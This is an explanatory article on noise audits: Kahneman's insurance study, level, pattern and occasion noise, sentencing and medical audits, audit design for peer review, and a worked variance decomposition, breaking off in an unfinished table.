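# Noise audits and their use in academic peer review

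## What a noise audit measures

A noise audit is a study in which several qualified people independently judge the same cases so that an organisation can see how much their judgements differ. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors coined the name after running such a study at a large insurance company. By then, researchers had spent decades running studies with much the same design on academic peer review, in which scholars assess each other's papers and grant proposals. These researchers called what they measured reliability.

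The insurance company wanted to know whether its underwriters, the employees who set the price of a policy, all worked in the same way. Company staff wrote the test files. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), Kahneman recalled that these were routine files of an expensive kind, such as cover for financial firms against fraud. According to the trade publication Insurance Thought Leadership, 48 underwriters read the files and named a premium. Claims adjusters, who decide what the company pays out, did the same with claims. *How noisy is your company?* (2021), strategy+business' review of the book that came out of the project, reports a median difference of 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between adjusters valuing the same claim. The company's executives had expected about 10%. When Kahneman and his co-authors put the question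 to 828 executives from a variety of industries, 10% was both the median and the most common answer, according to the passage that Arnold Kling quotes in his review for Econlib.

The percentage is the difference between the premiums set by two randomly chosen underwriters, divided by the average of the two premiums. An exactly typical pair is one underwriter asking $9,500 a year and another asking $16,700, although Insurance Thought Leadership, which gives this example, presents it as worse than typical. The gap is $7,200 and the average is $13,100, so the difference is 55%. A customer assigned to the second underwriter pays about three quarters more. The 10% difference that the executives had in mind would be closer to $12,450 against $13,750. To score a whole group, Collins explains in *Noise*, one repeats the calculation for every possible pair and averages the results, which gives the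 expected difference between two randomly chosen members.

The percentage shows how much a customer's price depends on which underwriter handles the file. Kahneman called this a lottery when he talked to the economist Steven Levitt for Freakonomics in 2021. The company loses money either way, since a quote that is too high drives business away and a quote that is too low brings in business at a loss. One senior executive put the yearly cost in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2018 Kahneman also concluded from these numbers that the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time", but that does not follow from the percentage alone. If the right premiums for the test files ran from $10,000 to $500,000, two underwriters could sit 50% apart on every file and still agree completely about which risks were more expensive to insure.

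The executives were so far off mostly because in ordinary work nobody sees two answers to the same file. Olivier Sibony, one of Kahneman's co-authors, points out in WBUR's *How To Cut Through The 'Noise' That Hinders Human Judgment* that a judge never hears what another judge would have given the same defendant. When two people do look at one case, the first answer tends to influence the second. Kahneman told Levitt about a university whose admissions readers wrote their grade on the front of an applicant's essay before passing it to a colleague. A psychologist suggested writing it on the back. The staff replied that they used to do that, but stopped because there had been so much disagreement. In an audit, the judges work alone so that one person's answer can't influence another's.

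Peer review has the same structure, with manuscripts or grant proposals in place of insurance files. At a journal, an editor either rejects a new manuscript at once or sends it to a few specialists, usually two or three. Each writes a report recommending acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor weighs the reports and decides, often after the author has revised the paper and the reviewers have looked at it again. Conferences, the main place of publication in much of computer science, review submissions in bulk and to a deadline. The organisers assign each submission to several reviewers, who give numerical scores and comments. The authors usually get a chance to reply, the reviewers discuss the submission, and a senior committee member recommends a decision. Grant panels judge proposed work. A few members score each proposal in advance, the whole panel meets to discuss and rank the proposals,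 and the funder pays for the highest-ranked ones until the money runs out. In all three settings, authors and applicants do not normally choose their reviewers, so the outcome can depend on who is assigned, as in the underwriting lottery.

### Bias, noise and the kinds of noise

In a noise audit, a case is anything to be assessed, such as an insurance file or a manuscript, and a judge is anyone who assesses it. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, as when one reviewer recommends accepting a manuscript and another recommends rejecting it. Bias is the average amount by which a set of judgements is above or below the correct value. If a journal's reviewers on average rate papers from famous universities half a point higher than the papers deserve, they are biased, even if they agree with each other perfectly. The book *Noise* illustrates the difference with two teams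 shooting at targets. One team's shots land close together, below and to the left of the bullseye, which shows bias. The other team's shots are scattered across the target around a centre near the bullseye, which shows noise.

The definition depends heavily on the word "unwanted". In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony defends the word by arguing that when two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong, so nobody could want the difference. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book in the Michigan Law Review, objects that by building "unwanted" into the definition, Kahneman and his co-authors avoid saying what makes a difference undesirable. This objection hardly matters for diagnoses but matters more for manuscripts, where an editor may have chosen two reviewers precisely because they would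 look for different things.

System noise is all the noise in an organisation's judgements of the same cases. Suppose every reviewer in a group scores the same fifty conference submissions from 1 to 10. The conference's system noise is the spread among the scores given to each submission, combined across all fifty.

Part of that spread is level noise, the differences between judges in overall severity. Over the same fifty submissions, one reviewer averages 4 and another averages 6, so an author whose paper goes to the first reviewer can expect a score about two points lower than the second would give.

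Adding two points to every score the severe reviewer gave would not make the two reviewers agree, because they like different papers. One forgives thin experiments when the idea is new, and the other forgives a stale idea when the experiments are thorough. This is pattern noise, the differences in how judges respond to particular cases after accounting for overall severity. Sibony and Sunstein illustrate it with two judges who rank the same ten cases. Their rankings will not match, whatever the judges' average levels.

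Some pattern noise is occasion noise, which is variation in one judge's judgements of the same case at different times. For example, a reviewer who gives a manuscript a 7 on Monday morning might have given it a 5 late on Friday, at the end of a pile. The book calls the rest, which comes from lasting differences between people, stable pattern noise.

These terms are easy to misapply, even in published accounts. strategy+business, for example, presents the underwriters' disagreement over one policy as pattern noise, but a disagreement over a single case can't be classified that way. The underwriter who quoted the higher price might quote high for everyone, which is level noise, or might dislike this sort of client in particular, which is pattern noise. To tell these apart, an auditor needs the same judges to assess many cases. To isolate occasion noise, the auditor also needs at least some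 judges to assess a case twice without recognising it. The auditor can then separate the types of noise with a standard variance decomposition.

Bias and noise can come from the same kind of fault. Kahneman told Levitt that "noise is produced by biases", because each judge leans in a personal direction and the differences between judges show up as scatter in the group. The Michigan Law Review notice extends this to social prejudice. Kahneman and his co-authors classify such prejudice as bias, but a prejudice that only some judges hold could just as well appear as stable pattern noise. If a few reviewers marked down papers with foreign-sounding author names, they would barely move a conference's average score, and in an audit they would look like people with unusual taste. High pattern noise in an audit may therefore partly reflect prejudice.

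The book claims, in a line Kling quotes, that "Noise is mostly a product not of level differences but of interactions", an interaction being a particular judge's response to a particular case. If that holds for peer review, correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, which is the easy fix, would remove the smaller part of the noise. The claim does not follow from the definitions, so it has to be measured at each journal or conference.

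### Seeing noise without knowing the answer

An auditor can measure noise without knowing the correct judgement. Collins explains this with a bathroom scale. Someone who does not know their own weight cannot tell whether the scale reads four kilograms heavy, but if they step on it three times in a minute and get three different numbers, they know that something is wrong with it. Similarly, if we remove the bullseye from the shooting picture, we can still see the scatter of the shots, but we cannot tell whether the tight cluster is centred or off to the left.

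Suppose two reviewers give a manuscript scores of 3 and 8. If the manuscript has one right score, at least one reviewer is wrong, and their errors add up to at least five points, whatever the right score is. The two scores are enough to show this. To show that the reviewers were too generous on average, we would also have to know the right score and compare it with their average of 5.5. In insurance, the right figure sometimes becomes known later, when the claims come in, but in peer review it rarely does. A rejected grant proposal leaves no results to check, and a paper's later citations are a slow and poor measure of its merit.

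This convenience is a large part of the method's appeal, but it also means that a finding of little noise does not show that the judgements are good. Ten reviewers who all distrust a new method, for example, will agree closely in rejecting papers that use it. Kahneman made a related point about pooling opinions in the 2018 conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen. Averaging the judgements of a dozen underwriters, he said, would remove the noise but leave whatever error they share, and the agreement would make everyone more confident in it.

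### An old subject with a new name

Kahneman and three colleagues brought the idea to managers in a 2016 article in Harvard Business Review. By Collins's account, the article covered ten kinds of decision in two financial firms, and judges differed by an average of 48% in one firm and 60% in the other. Experience did not seem to reduce these differences. The book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, by Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, followed in 2021.

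Psychologists and medical researchers studied noise long before the term was used this way. They used "inter-rater reliability" for the agreement between different judges and "intra-rater reliability" for a judge's agreement with their own earlier answers. In *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) looked for noise in doctors' decisions and found 14 studies, none of which discussed noise as such. One of them, a survey of surgeons by Rutkow and colleagues, was effectively a noise audit. The surgeons said whether they would operate in each of 19 test cases, and more than 90% of them agreed in only 5. When they answered the same questions again later, at least a fifth of the answers had reversed in 12 of the 19 cases. The survey also included nine control cases, and agreement was above 95% on eight of them, so the surgeons were able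 to agree about some patients.

Criminal justice has similar precedents. Kling quotes the book on a 1977 survey by William Austin and Thomas Williams, which asked 47 judges to sentence the same hypothetical offenders. Their sentences for one burglary ranged from thirty days in jail to five years. In another study, cited by Sibony and Sunstein, the average sentence was seven years and the difference between two randomly chosen judges was three and a half years. That difference is half the average sentence, about the same proportion as among the underwriters.

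The older reliability terms do not correspond exactly to the newer noise terms. A reliability coefficient usually compares the disagreement between judges with the real differences between cases, whereas the insurance percentages measure only the disagreement. The same amount of noise can therefore produce high reliability when manuscripts vary widely and low reliability when they are nearly equal. In their text, Dlugos and colleagues mistakenly equate level noise with inter-rater reliability and pattern noise with intra-rater reliability. Intra-rater reliability corresponds only to occasion noise, while measures of inter-rater reliability can capture disagreement due to severity, taste and mood. The table in the same review correctly defines pattern noise as an interaction between judge and case.

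Sunstein told an interviewer that he and his co-authors thought they had "discovered a new continent", which annoyed people who already worked on the subject. Gelman, in *Thinking fast, slow, and not at all* (2021), notes that the book's index lists neither W. E. Deming, who built industrial quality control around the study of variation, nor Fischer Black, who wrote a well-known paper on noise in financial markets. Kling makes the same complaint about Deming and his predecessor Walter Shewhart. The complaint is fair as history, but it doesn't undermine the method. If anything, it means that a good deal of tested statistics was available for noise audits before anyone called them that.

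### How far to trust the book

Other objections concern the evidence. Gelman, a statistician, discussed an error that Rachael Meager had spotted in the book, the claim that wherever there is causality there is correlation. In her counterexample, a driver on a hill presses the accelerator just hard enough to hold a steady speed, so the pedal affects the speed but the two show no correlation. Gelman thought that authors who could make this mistake might not understand the statistics of noise well either, though he admitted that he was reacting to the title, one mistake and an interview. A noise audit does not rely on the mistaken claim.

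A year later, in *Gaurav Sood’s review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, Gelman passed on a more serious complaint. He endorsed Sood's view that the book's topic is important and its approach interesting, but that its recommendations rest on a selective and uncritical reading of an often weak literature. His example was a study of menus. The book reports that a calorie count affects diners' choices more strongly when they read it before the name of the dish, and cites Hebrew speakers, who read from right to left, as support. To Gelman this looked like the work of Brian Wansink, a food researcher at Cornell; journals have retracted many of his papers. Kahneman had relied on weak studies before. As UnHerd recalls in its review, his earlier bestseller, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, gave a chapter to experiments in which barely noticeable cues, such as a screensaver showing banknotes, supposedly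 changed how people behaved, and other scientists could not reproduce them. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that the new book was "still green, not ripe", but he was 87 and did not have the fifteen years he would have liked to spend on it.

These problems most affect claims about what causes noise and what reduces it, such as the claim that judges sentence more harshly on hot days, or that presenting information in a certain order steadies people's judgement. To support such a claim, a study has to detect a small effect in messy data, so where the book offers only one study, it is sensible to wait for another. The definitions and the arithmetic by which bias and noise each add to the total error are unaffected, because they do not depend on any experiment. Work done long before the book, by people such as Rutkow, Austin and Williams, also supports the finding that professionals disagree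 widely over identical cases.

The insurance figures are harder to assess. They come from a consulting project at an unnamed company, and Kahneman has not always given the same ones. In 2018 he put the difference at 50% for underwriters and "like 58 percent" for claims assessors, against 55% and 43% in the book. He may have been quoting from memory or averaging in some other way. For the claims assessors, the two versions differ by 15 points, which is more than all the noise the executives had expected. The exact numbers are therefore unreliable, but it seems much safer to say that the true figure was several times 10%. Results from the two firms in the 2016 article support this, as do those from an investment firm that Sibony described to McKinsey Quarterly, whose analysts valued one company from the same accounts and differed by 44% on average. However, the same small group of authors made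 all of these results public.

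## Choosing the cases, the judges and the questions

Appendix A of *Noise* gives a procedure for running an audit, and the Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* condenses it into a list of steps. An organisation forms a project team, prepares cases and a questionnaire, gets its leaders to commit to the result, has its judges work through the cases separately, and analyses the answers. Most of what the audit can show depends on choices the team makes before any judge sees a case, and nearly all of these choices have drawbacks.

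### Before anyone writes a case

A noise audit makes sense only if the organisation agrees that its judges ought to reach similar answers. Kahneman put this premise in its strongest form when he told McKinsey Quarterly that judges in a court should be interchangeable and should give identical sentences in identical cases. An insurer will readily accept that, but a journal editor who sent a manuscript to one statistician and one clinician may not. It is much better to hear that objection before the audit than after.

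The team needs experts in the work under study, a project manager, and a sponsor senior enough to answer for the quality of the judgements. The experts write the cases, so they can't also serve as judges, which significantly reduces the pool of judges in a field where only a dozen people are qualified.

Before the audit starts, the team shows the leaders the case materials and the possible outcomes, asks for objections, and gets a promise to accept the results. Otherwise, a manager who dislikes the findings can say that the cases were unrealistic. The Uncertainty Project also suggests asking the leaders how much disagreement they expect between two judges and how much they would accept. The insurance executives' guess of 10% was only an estimate of the disagreement they expected. For a journal or a funder, the acceptable level is probably more useful to know, because without a limit an editor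 can call any amount of disagreement healthy.

### Short invented cases or a full file

The Uncertainty Project calls writing the cases the most crucial step, since nobody will trust an audit whose cases do not resemble the real work. If the team invents the cases, it can control how they differ, and no judge will have seen them before. Real files contain the detail that professionals use, but a judge may recognise one and remember the outcome. Two audits of criminal sentencing show how much the choice between invented and real cases matters.

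In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) used very short invented cases. Interviewers visited 264 US federal judges in the autumn of 1979, and the main results cover 208 of them. Each judge read sixteen cards, each giving seven facts about an offender: the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age, criminal record and role, whether the offender had pleaded guilty or gone to trial, the sum of money involved, and either the use of a weapon or membership in a criminal organisation. The judge could impose any combination of prison, supervision and a fine.

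Each fact had only two possible values, mostly extremes. An offender had either no record or twelve arrests and four convictions, and the amount taken was either under $1,000 or over $100,000. Seven facts with two values each allow 128 combinations. The researchers used sixteen, balanced so that they could estimate the effect of each fact separately. In one case, a middle-aged offender with no record led an armed bank robbery, seriously injured someone, and got less than $1,000.

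The survey by Clancy and colleagues is the source of the sentencing figures that Sibony and Sunstein quote, in which two judges typically differ by half the average sentence. Clancy and colleagues warn that the average has no meaning by itself, because it depends on their artificial mix of cases. The same must be true of the difference between judges. If the survey had included a larger share of minor frauds, both numbers would have changed, and not necessarily in proportion.

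They also defended putting so few facts on the cards, since earlier research suggested that people who decide on sentences and parole use no more than about five factors. Later in the interview, the judges rated how much each fact should matter, and these ratings closely matched the sentences they had given, with some correlations above 0.9. The judges were evidently reading the cards and applying their own views with some consistency. This doesn't show whether they would disagree as much over a real defendant, and Clancy and colleagues treated the figures as indicators of disagreement rather than measurements of what happens in court.

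Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision‐making*, think short written cases are a poor basis for measuring noise because they lack detail and realism, and the judges who answer them have nothing at stake. The samples also tend to be small and mixed, which makes it hard to separate noise from the effects of experience, for example. Uhl told the Cambridge Institute of Criminology that the answers are "cheap talk". A busy judge may spend only five minutes on a hypothetical crime, and the researcher may then mistake the judge's lack of attention for inconsistency.

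He avoided this problem by using a Polish exam for people at the start of a judicial career. Every candidate received the same court file of more than 100 pages and had 390 minutes to write a sentencing judgement and justify it at length. The result affected their careers, so they had good reason to concentrate. The 232 candidates in the sample all sentenced the same defendant without knowing what the others had written.

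Of these candidates, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Those who chose the same type of punishment still disagreed about the amount. Prison terms ran from a few months to several years, and the largest fines were many times the smallest. Polish law sets ranges of punishment so that judges can adjust for the circumstances of a crime. Uhl and Pickett conclude that these ranges also let judges treat identical defendants differently.

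The candidates disagreed despite a thick file and a strong incentive, which is good evidence that short cases are not the only cause of disagreement. But the exam has weaknesses as an audit. The candidates were beginners, and experienced judges who hear each other's sentences discussed at work might have come to agree more. The candidates were also writing for examiners, so they might have chosen the sentence that was easiest to justify on paper, which could make the spread wider or narrower than in court.

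### Many judges or many cases

A noise audit mainly requires judges' time. The 208 American interviews lasted about ninety minutes each, or about 310 hours in total, and produced more than 3,300 sentences along with answers to many other questions. The Polish exam allowed its 232 candidates about 1,500 hours in total and produced one sentence from each. The researchers could use that much time only because the candidates had to sit the exam anyway.

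Giving one case to many judges shows precisely how much they disagree about it, but not whether they would disagree as much about another case. Unlike the American survey, the Polish study used only one case, so it also can't separate level noise from pattern noise.

At the other extreme are audits with a handful of judges and many cases. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (2026), three emergency medicine specialists used the same checklist to decide whether 117 real patients had been given a urinary catheter without good reason. One specialist found an inappropriate catheter in 0.9% of the patients, another in 8.5% and the third in 25.6%. This is strong evidence that the hospital's rate would depend on who did the checking. With only three judges, though, replacing one could change the range completely, so the results are limited evidence about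 specialists in general.

This trade-off is unusually severe in peer review. If a careful report takes five hours, assessing ten test manuscripts takes a reviewer more than a working week. Auditors will therefore usually have to give each reviewer only a few cases, or use cases shorter than a manuscript.

The mix of cases matters as well as their number. Clancy and colleagues used extreme facts, so their offenders differed greatly, which by itself made the judges' disagreement a smaller share of the total variation. That share would have been larger if the cases had been sixteen middling bank robberies. In *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Examiner IV Designs*, Sigstad, Uhl and Šoltés (2026) registered a plan to test the effect of the mix by randomly assigning Polish prosecutors to four groups, whose cases range from shoplifting alone to a wide variety of crimes. Comparing the groups should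 show whether prosecutors disagree mainly about which types of crime are serious or also about cases of the same type.

### The scale

Judges can answer in dollars, months, points, ranks or categories, and the choice of scale can change the finding. Clancy and colleagues analysed the same sentencing exercise in five ways and reported how much of the variation came from the cases, from the judges' overall severity, and from judges responding differently to particular cases.

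| What the researchers analysed | Differences between cases | Overall severity of judges | Responses to particular cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison or no prison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |
| Combined severity score | 20% | 65% | 15% |

Someone could quote the 10% to play down the differences in severity, or the 65% to alarm people. The 65% needs particular care. To combine prison, supervision and fines into one number, the researchers had each judge rate nine sample sentences from extremely lenient to extremely severe, then scored the judge's own sixteen sentences on the resulting scale. Two judges who both impose two years in prison therefore get different scores if one considers that harsh and the other mild. In a further analysis, 39% of the variation came from differences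 in how severe the judges thought a given sentence was, and only 16% from actual harshness or leniency. For a defendant, the row on the length of the prison term is much more informative.

A review score of 6 out of 10 may mean "accept" to one reviewer and "reject" to another, so an audit that collects only scores can find noise where reviewers agree on the recommendation. Giving both a score and a recommendation takes a reviewer a few extra seconds.

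### Collecting the answers

The Uncertainty Project advises having all the judges complete the exercise separately but at the same time, for example over half a day. The team promises that nobody will share individual answers. It still needs a code number for each judge, because it can't calculate level noise without knowing which answers came from the same person.

It also advises the team to call the exercise a decision-making study and to avoid the words "noise audit" in front of the judges. A judge who knows that the subject is disagreement may try to guess what colleagues will say, which would make the organisation look more consistent than it is. But judges who discover the purpose later may feel tricked and refuse to take part again. This is a greater risk for journals and conferences, which depend on volunteers, than for an insurance company.

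*How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* reports that experts contradict themselves in fields from medicine to weather forecasting, so a team that repeats cases to measure occasion noise mostly wants to know how often this happens. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, 65 examiners received ten sets of handwriting a second time, typically with about seventy other sets in between. Their second conclusion was identical to the first in 68% of the repeats and within one category of it in 92%. They switched from one end of the scale to the other in only 1%, so most of the inconsistency was in how strongly they stated a conclusion.

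After assessing seventy handwriting samples, a judge will remember any one of them less clearly, so a sample can be repeated. No reviewer could read seventy manuscripts between two readings of the same paper, and many would remember the paper anyway. Waiting several months helps, but by then the reviewer may have learned something that justifies a different score. Each repeated case also takes the place of a new one.

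Clancy and colleagues did not repeat any cases, so their survey could not identify occasion noise, but their results still include some of it. A judge who was irritable on the day of the interview might have been harsher with all sixteen offenders, and the analysis would have counted this as overall severity. It would have counted a lapse of attention on a single card as a response to that case. The survey therefore does not quite support their conclusion that the results probably understate the real disparity because changes in a judge's sentencing over time are missing.

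After the last case, the judges fill in the questionnaire. It asks which facts mattered most in each case and how the judges think their answers compare with the average. The last question tests whether harsh judges know they are harsh. Uhl suspects that many don't, because they assume everyone else sentences as they do.

Such questions can also show where disagreement comes from. Clancy and colleagues asked each judge what four of the sentences were meant to achieve. In twelve of the sixteen cases, no single purpose had the support of more than half the judges who answered. Judges who wanted to keep the offender away from the public tended to give longer prison terms than those who hoped for rehabilitation, although the researchers accepted weaker statistical evidence for this than is usual. Among 116 judges with full questionnaires, attitudes to punishment, political outlook, region and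 similar factors accounted for about 40% of the differences in average prison time, so much of the disagreement reflected settled views. But people give their reasons after the decision, and may be making them up.

A checklist avoids some of this, because judges record their reasoning as they go. In the catheter study, the disagreement was concentrated in two of the ten items. One of them, a bladder disorder caused by nerve damage, accounted for 48% of one specialist's excess ticks. When the researchers removed that item, the highest rate was about three times the lowest instead of about thirty times. An overall score from each specialist would have shown that they disagreed, but not on which items.

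### A second round

Some teams let the judges see each other's answers and revise their own. Ewen, Canessa and colleagues (2026) did so in *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, with seven wildlife disease experts. The experts considered a plan to release the sihek, a kingfisher from Guam that had died out in the wild, on Palmyra Atoll in the Pacific. For seven disease-causing organisms, they estimated quantities such as the chance that a bird would arrive infected and the number of birds that would die. They first answered alone, then saw each other's estimates without names, discussed them online and could revise their own.

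The team measured noise with the same percentage as in the insurance audit. Across twenty quantities, noise rose for nine, fell for seven and stayed the same for four. The average change was a rise of 4.8 percentage points. The discussion failed to bring this panel's estimates closer together, but the result does not show that discussion makes experts noisier. More than half of the net rise came from one quantity, the number of deaths from West Nile virus, where the difference between experts went from 69% to 120%. Seven experts also form only 21 pairs, and an expert who revises an estimate alters six of them.

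Ewen and colleagues think the experts disagreed mainly because they had lasting differences in how they expected the diseases to behave, and less because they misunderstood the questions. This is plausible, since discussion should have cleared up most misunderstandings. However, the team could not run the training session that its method recommends, and with only one panel, nobody can tell how much that mattered.

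The percentages, which ran from 84% to 169% in the second round, may exaggerate the disagreement. If one expert puts the chance of infection at 1% and another at 3%, they differ by 100% of their average. Had the team asked for the chance that the bird would arrive healthy, the same opinions would have been 99% and 97%, a difference of about 2%. So it means little that the figures exceed the 40–60% that, as Ewen and colleagues note, executives found intolerable in financial judgements.

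The premise of a noise audit may also not have applied. The team had looked for experts with varied backgrounds, and it writes that some noise is desirable when the aim is to gather a range of judgements. The spread is still worth reporting to whoever makes the decision, but it isn't necessarily a fault in the experts.

### Faults to look for in a published audit

Studies often report results for fewer judges than their methods sections describe. Clancy and colleagues interviewed 264 judges, but their main tables cover 208, and the combined severity score seems to rest on about 124, going by the group sizes. If the judges who dropped out were careless or had unusual views, the remaining judges will look more consistent than the full group would have.

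Readers also need to know who chose the cases and why. An audit that uses only borderline cases will overstate the disagreement in the organisation's ordinary work, and one that uses only obvious cases will understate it. A few cases that everyone should find easy, like those Rutkow and colleagues gave their surgeons, at least show whether the judges were paying attention.

Comparing the averages of judges who answered different cases is a more serious fault. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) reports an audit of the people who write the answer keys for tests of AI systems. Nearly everyone in the laboratory answered every question, but paid online workers, who judged whether statements such as "He drinks milk" were plausible, each did as many as they liked. A worker who happened to get mostly plausible statements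 would have a higher average than a colleague with the same opinions, and the formula for level noise would count the difference as noise. The same error can occur with conference reviewers, because each sees a different handful of papers.

Finally, the formula may not measure noise. For pattern noise, Kejriwal and colleagues began with the spread of the average answers across questions. They noticed that this measure comes to 0.49 when everybody agrees that sixty statements are plausible and forty are not, though it should be zero. Their replacement measures how much the amount of disagreement varies from question to question. It is zero when everybody agrees, but it is also zero when the workers split evenly on every question, because the amount of disagreement is then the same throughout. Anyone reading an audit can catch such errors by trying its formula on two small invented tables,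 one in which all the judges agree and one in which they disagree as much as possible.

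## Separating the kinds of noise, and noise from bias

An audit produces a table of scores, with a row for each case and a column for each judge. In the invented example below, reviewers A, B and C each scored the same four papers out of 10.

| | A | B | C | Paper average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Paper 2 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Paper 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Paper 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
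| Reviewer average | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The noise is the variation among the scores in each row. Paper 1 has an average of 8, so A's score is two points above it and the other two scores are one point below. The squares of these differences are 4, 1 and 1. Over all four papers the squares add up to 16, and dividing by the twelve scores gives 1.33. The system noise is the square root of this, 1.15 points, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from its paper's average.

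Statisticians call an average squared distance of this kind a variance. The reviewers' own averages are 7, 6 and 5. Their variance around the overall average of 6 is 0.67, which is the square of the level noise.

To see what remains, subtract a point from each of A's scores and add a point to each of C's, so that all three reviewers average 6. Paper 1 now has scores of 9, 7 and 8, and paper 2 has 6, 8 and 7. The reviewers are now equally severe, but A still prefers paper 1 and B still prefers paper 2. The squared differences within the rows now average 0.67, which is the square of the pattern noise. In general:

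system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

In the example, the first formula becomes 1.33 = 0.67 + 0.67, apart from rounding. The second can't be filled in because each reviewer scored each paper only once.

The variance of the paper averages (8, 7, 5 and 4) is 2.5. Published audits sometimes count this as noise, but it isn't, because papers are supposed to get different scores. Kejriwal and colleagues, whose formula for pattern noise had a similar fault, calculate system noise from the spread of every score in the table, though they recognise that not all of this variation is unwanted. Here their method would give a variance of 3.83, which is the 2.5 between papers plus 1.33 of actual noise. They also write, wrongly, that level noise is zero only if the judges make identical decisions. If one reviewer gives two papers 8 and 4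 and another gives them 4 and 8, both reviewers average 6, so level noise is zero even though they disagree on both papers.

### Why the squares add

A's score for paper 1 is two points above the paper's average, one point because A is generous and one because A particularly likes this paper. On paper 2, A's generosity again adds a point, but A's taste subtracts one, so the score is exactly average. Because severity and taste reinforce each other on some papers and cancel on others, their sizes in points do not simply add up. Level noise and pattern noise are each 0.82 points in the example, but together they make 1.15 points of system noise rather than their sum of 1.63.

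If *l* is the effect of a reviewer's severity and *p* the effect of their taste on one paper, the squared difference is (*l* + *p*)² = *l*² + 2*lp* + *p*². Severity is the reviewer's average difference from the others, so the remaining differences, *p*, must add up to zero over that reviewer's papers. For A, they are 1, −1, 0 and 0. The 2*lp* terms therefore cancel when summed over the papers, leaving only the squares, as in the Pythagorean theorem.

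Removing one component of noise therefore reduces the total noise by a smaller proportion than that component's share of the variance. Correcting perfectly for severity would halve the squared noise in the example but reduce the noise in points only from 1.15 to 0.82, or by 29%. In the survey of American judges by Clancy and colleagues, overall severity accounted for 21% of the variation in prison terms and responses to particular cases for 34%. By the same arithmetic, making all the judges equally severe on average would have reduced the noise in prison terms by only about a fifth.

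Squaring also makes differences look larger. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that the insurance executives who expected a 10% difference and got 55% had underestimated the variance of the noise about 32-fold. In units of the premium, they were wrong by a factor of five or six. Auditors should specify whether they are reporting variance or a figure in the original units. Most readers will find a figure in points or dollars much easier to interpret.

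### Adding the correct scores

Nothing so far has required a correct score, but bias does. Suppose the correct score of every paper is one point below its average, so that the four papers deserve 7, 6, 4 and 3. The errors on paper 1 are then 3, 0 and 0. Over all twelve scores, the average error is 1, which is the bias, and the average squared error is 2.33. These figures fit the formula

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

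since 2.33 = 1² + 1.33. The middle term vanishes here too, because the reviewers' differences from a paper's average add up to zero in each row.

In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman called the equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, because everyone already agrees that bias is a problem and noise enters the equation in the same way. He suspected that noise is often the larger of the two. In the example, noise is slightly larger. The typical error (the square root of 2.33) is 1.53 points. Removing the bias would reduce it to 1.15, and removing the noise would reduce it to 1.

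Now suppose the correct scores are two points above the averages, at 10, 9, 7 and 6. The bias becomes −2 and the mean squared error rises to 5.33. The squared noise is still 1.33, because the reviewers' scores haven't changed.

When the shared error differs from paper to paper, the auditor has to square the bias for each paper and use the average of those squares in the formula. Suppose the correct scores are now 7, 8, 4 and 5, and the reviewers as a group overrate papers 1 and 3 by a point, perhaps because the topic is fashionable, and underrate papers 2 and 4 by a point. Their average error is zero, so using the overall bias in the formula would give a mean squared error of 1.33, when it is actually 2.33.

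This kind of shared error can do more damage than a uniform one, even though the mean squared error is the same. A conference with room for one paper will take paper 1, although paper 2 is better. When every score is a point too high, the order stays the same and the conference chooses correctly. In Arbuzov's model, too, a shift in all the scores makes no difference when a fixed number of candidates get through, but it changes how many get through when the organisation has set a pass mark in advance.

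Kahneman and his co-authors apply the error equation only to judgements that have a true value. It is doubtful that a review score has one, so the bias term is often hypothetical in peer review.

### Estimating the noise of a whole reviewer pool

Dividing by the number of scores measures the noise only for these three reviewers and four papers. The organizers of a conference with a thousand reviewers would rather know how much noise to expect from any reviewer, so they must treat A, B and C as a sample.

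Long before the first noise audit, educational psychologists developed a way to separate kinds of noise, called generalizability theory. Shavelson and Webb, in *Generalizability Theory*, cite a 1963 article by Lee Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser as the first on the theory. According to Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, most researchers trace the theory to a 1972 monograph by the same three and Nanda, but the monograph was based mainly on research from the 1960s. Older test theory divided a score (*X*) into a true score (*T*) and a single error (*E*). *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, writes the older theory as *X* = *T* + *E* and the newer one as *X* = *T* + *E*₁ + *E*₂ + …. Level noise and pattern noise are two such errors.

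The researcher uses analysis of variance to estimate a variance, called a variance component, for each source. The calculation for the example is short enough to do by hand.

The squares of the twelve remainders in the table, after accounting for papers and reviewers, add up to 8. Only six of the remainders can vary freely, because they must add up to zero in every row and every column. Dividing 8 by 6 gives 1.33.

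The squared distances of the reviewers' averages from 6 add up to 2, and dividing by one fewer than the number of reviewers gives 1. But each reviewer read only four papers, and a reviewer who happened to like those four would look generous without being so. Dividing the remainder by the number of papers estimates this effect, 1.33 ÷ 4 = 0.33. Subtracting it leaves 0.67 for real differences in severity.

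The same procedure gives the component for papers. The papers' averages have a sample variance of 3.33. Chance accounts for 1.33 ÷ 3 = 0.44 of this, which leaves 2.89.

| | Dividing by the number of scores | Sample estimate |
|---|---|---|
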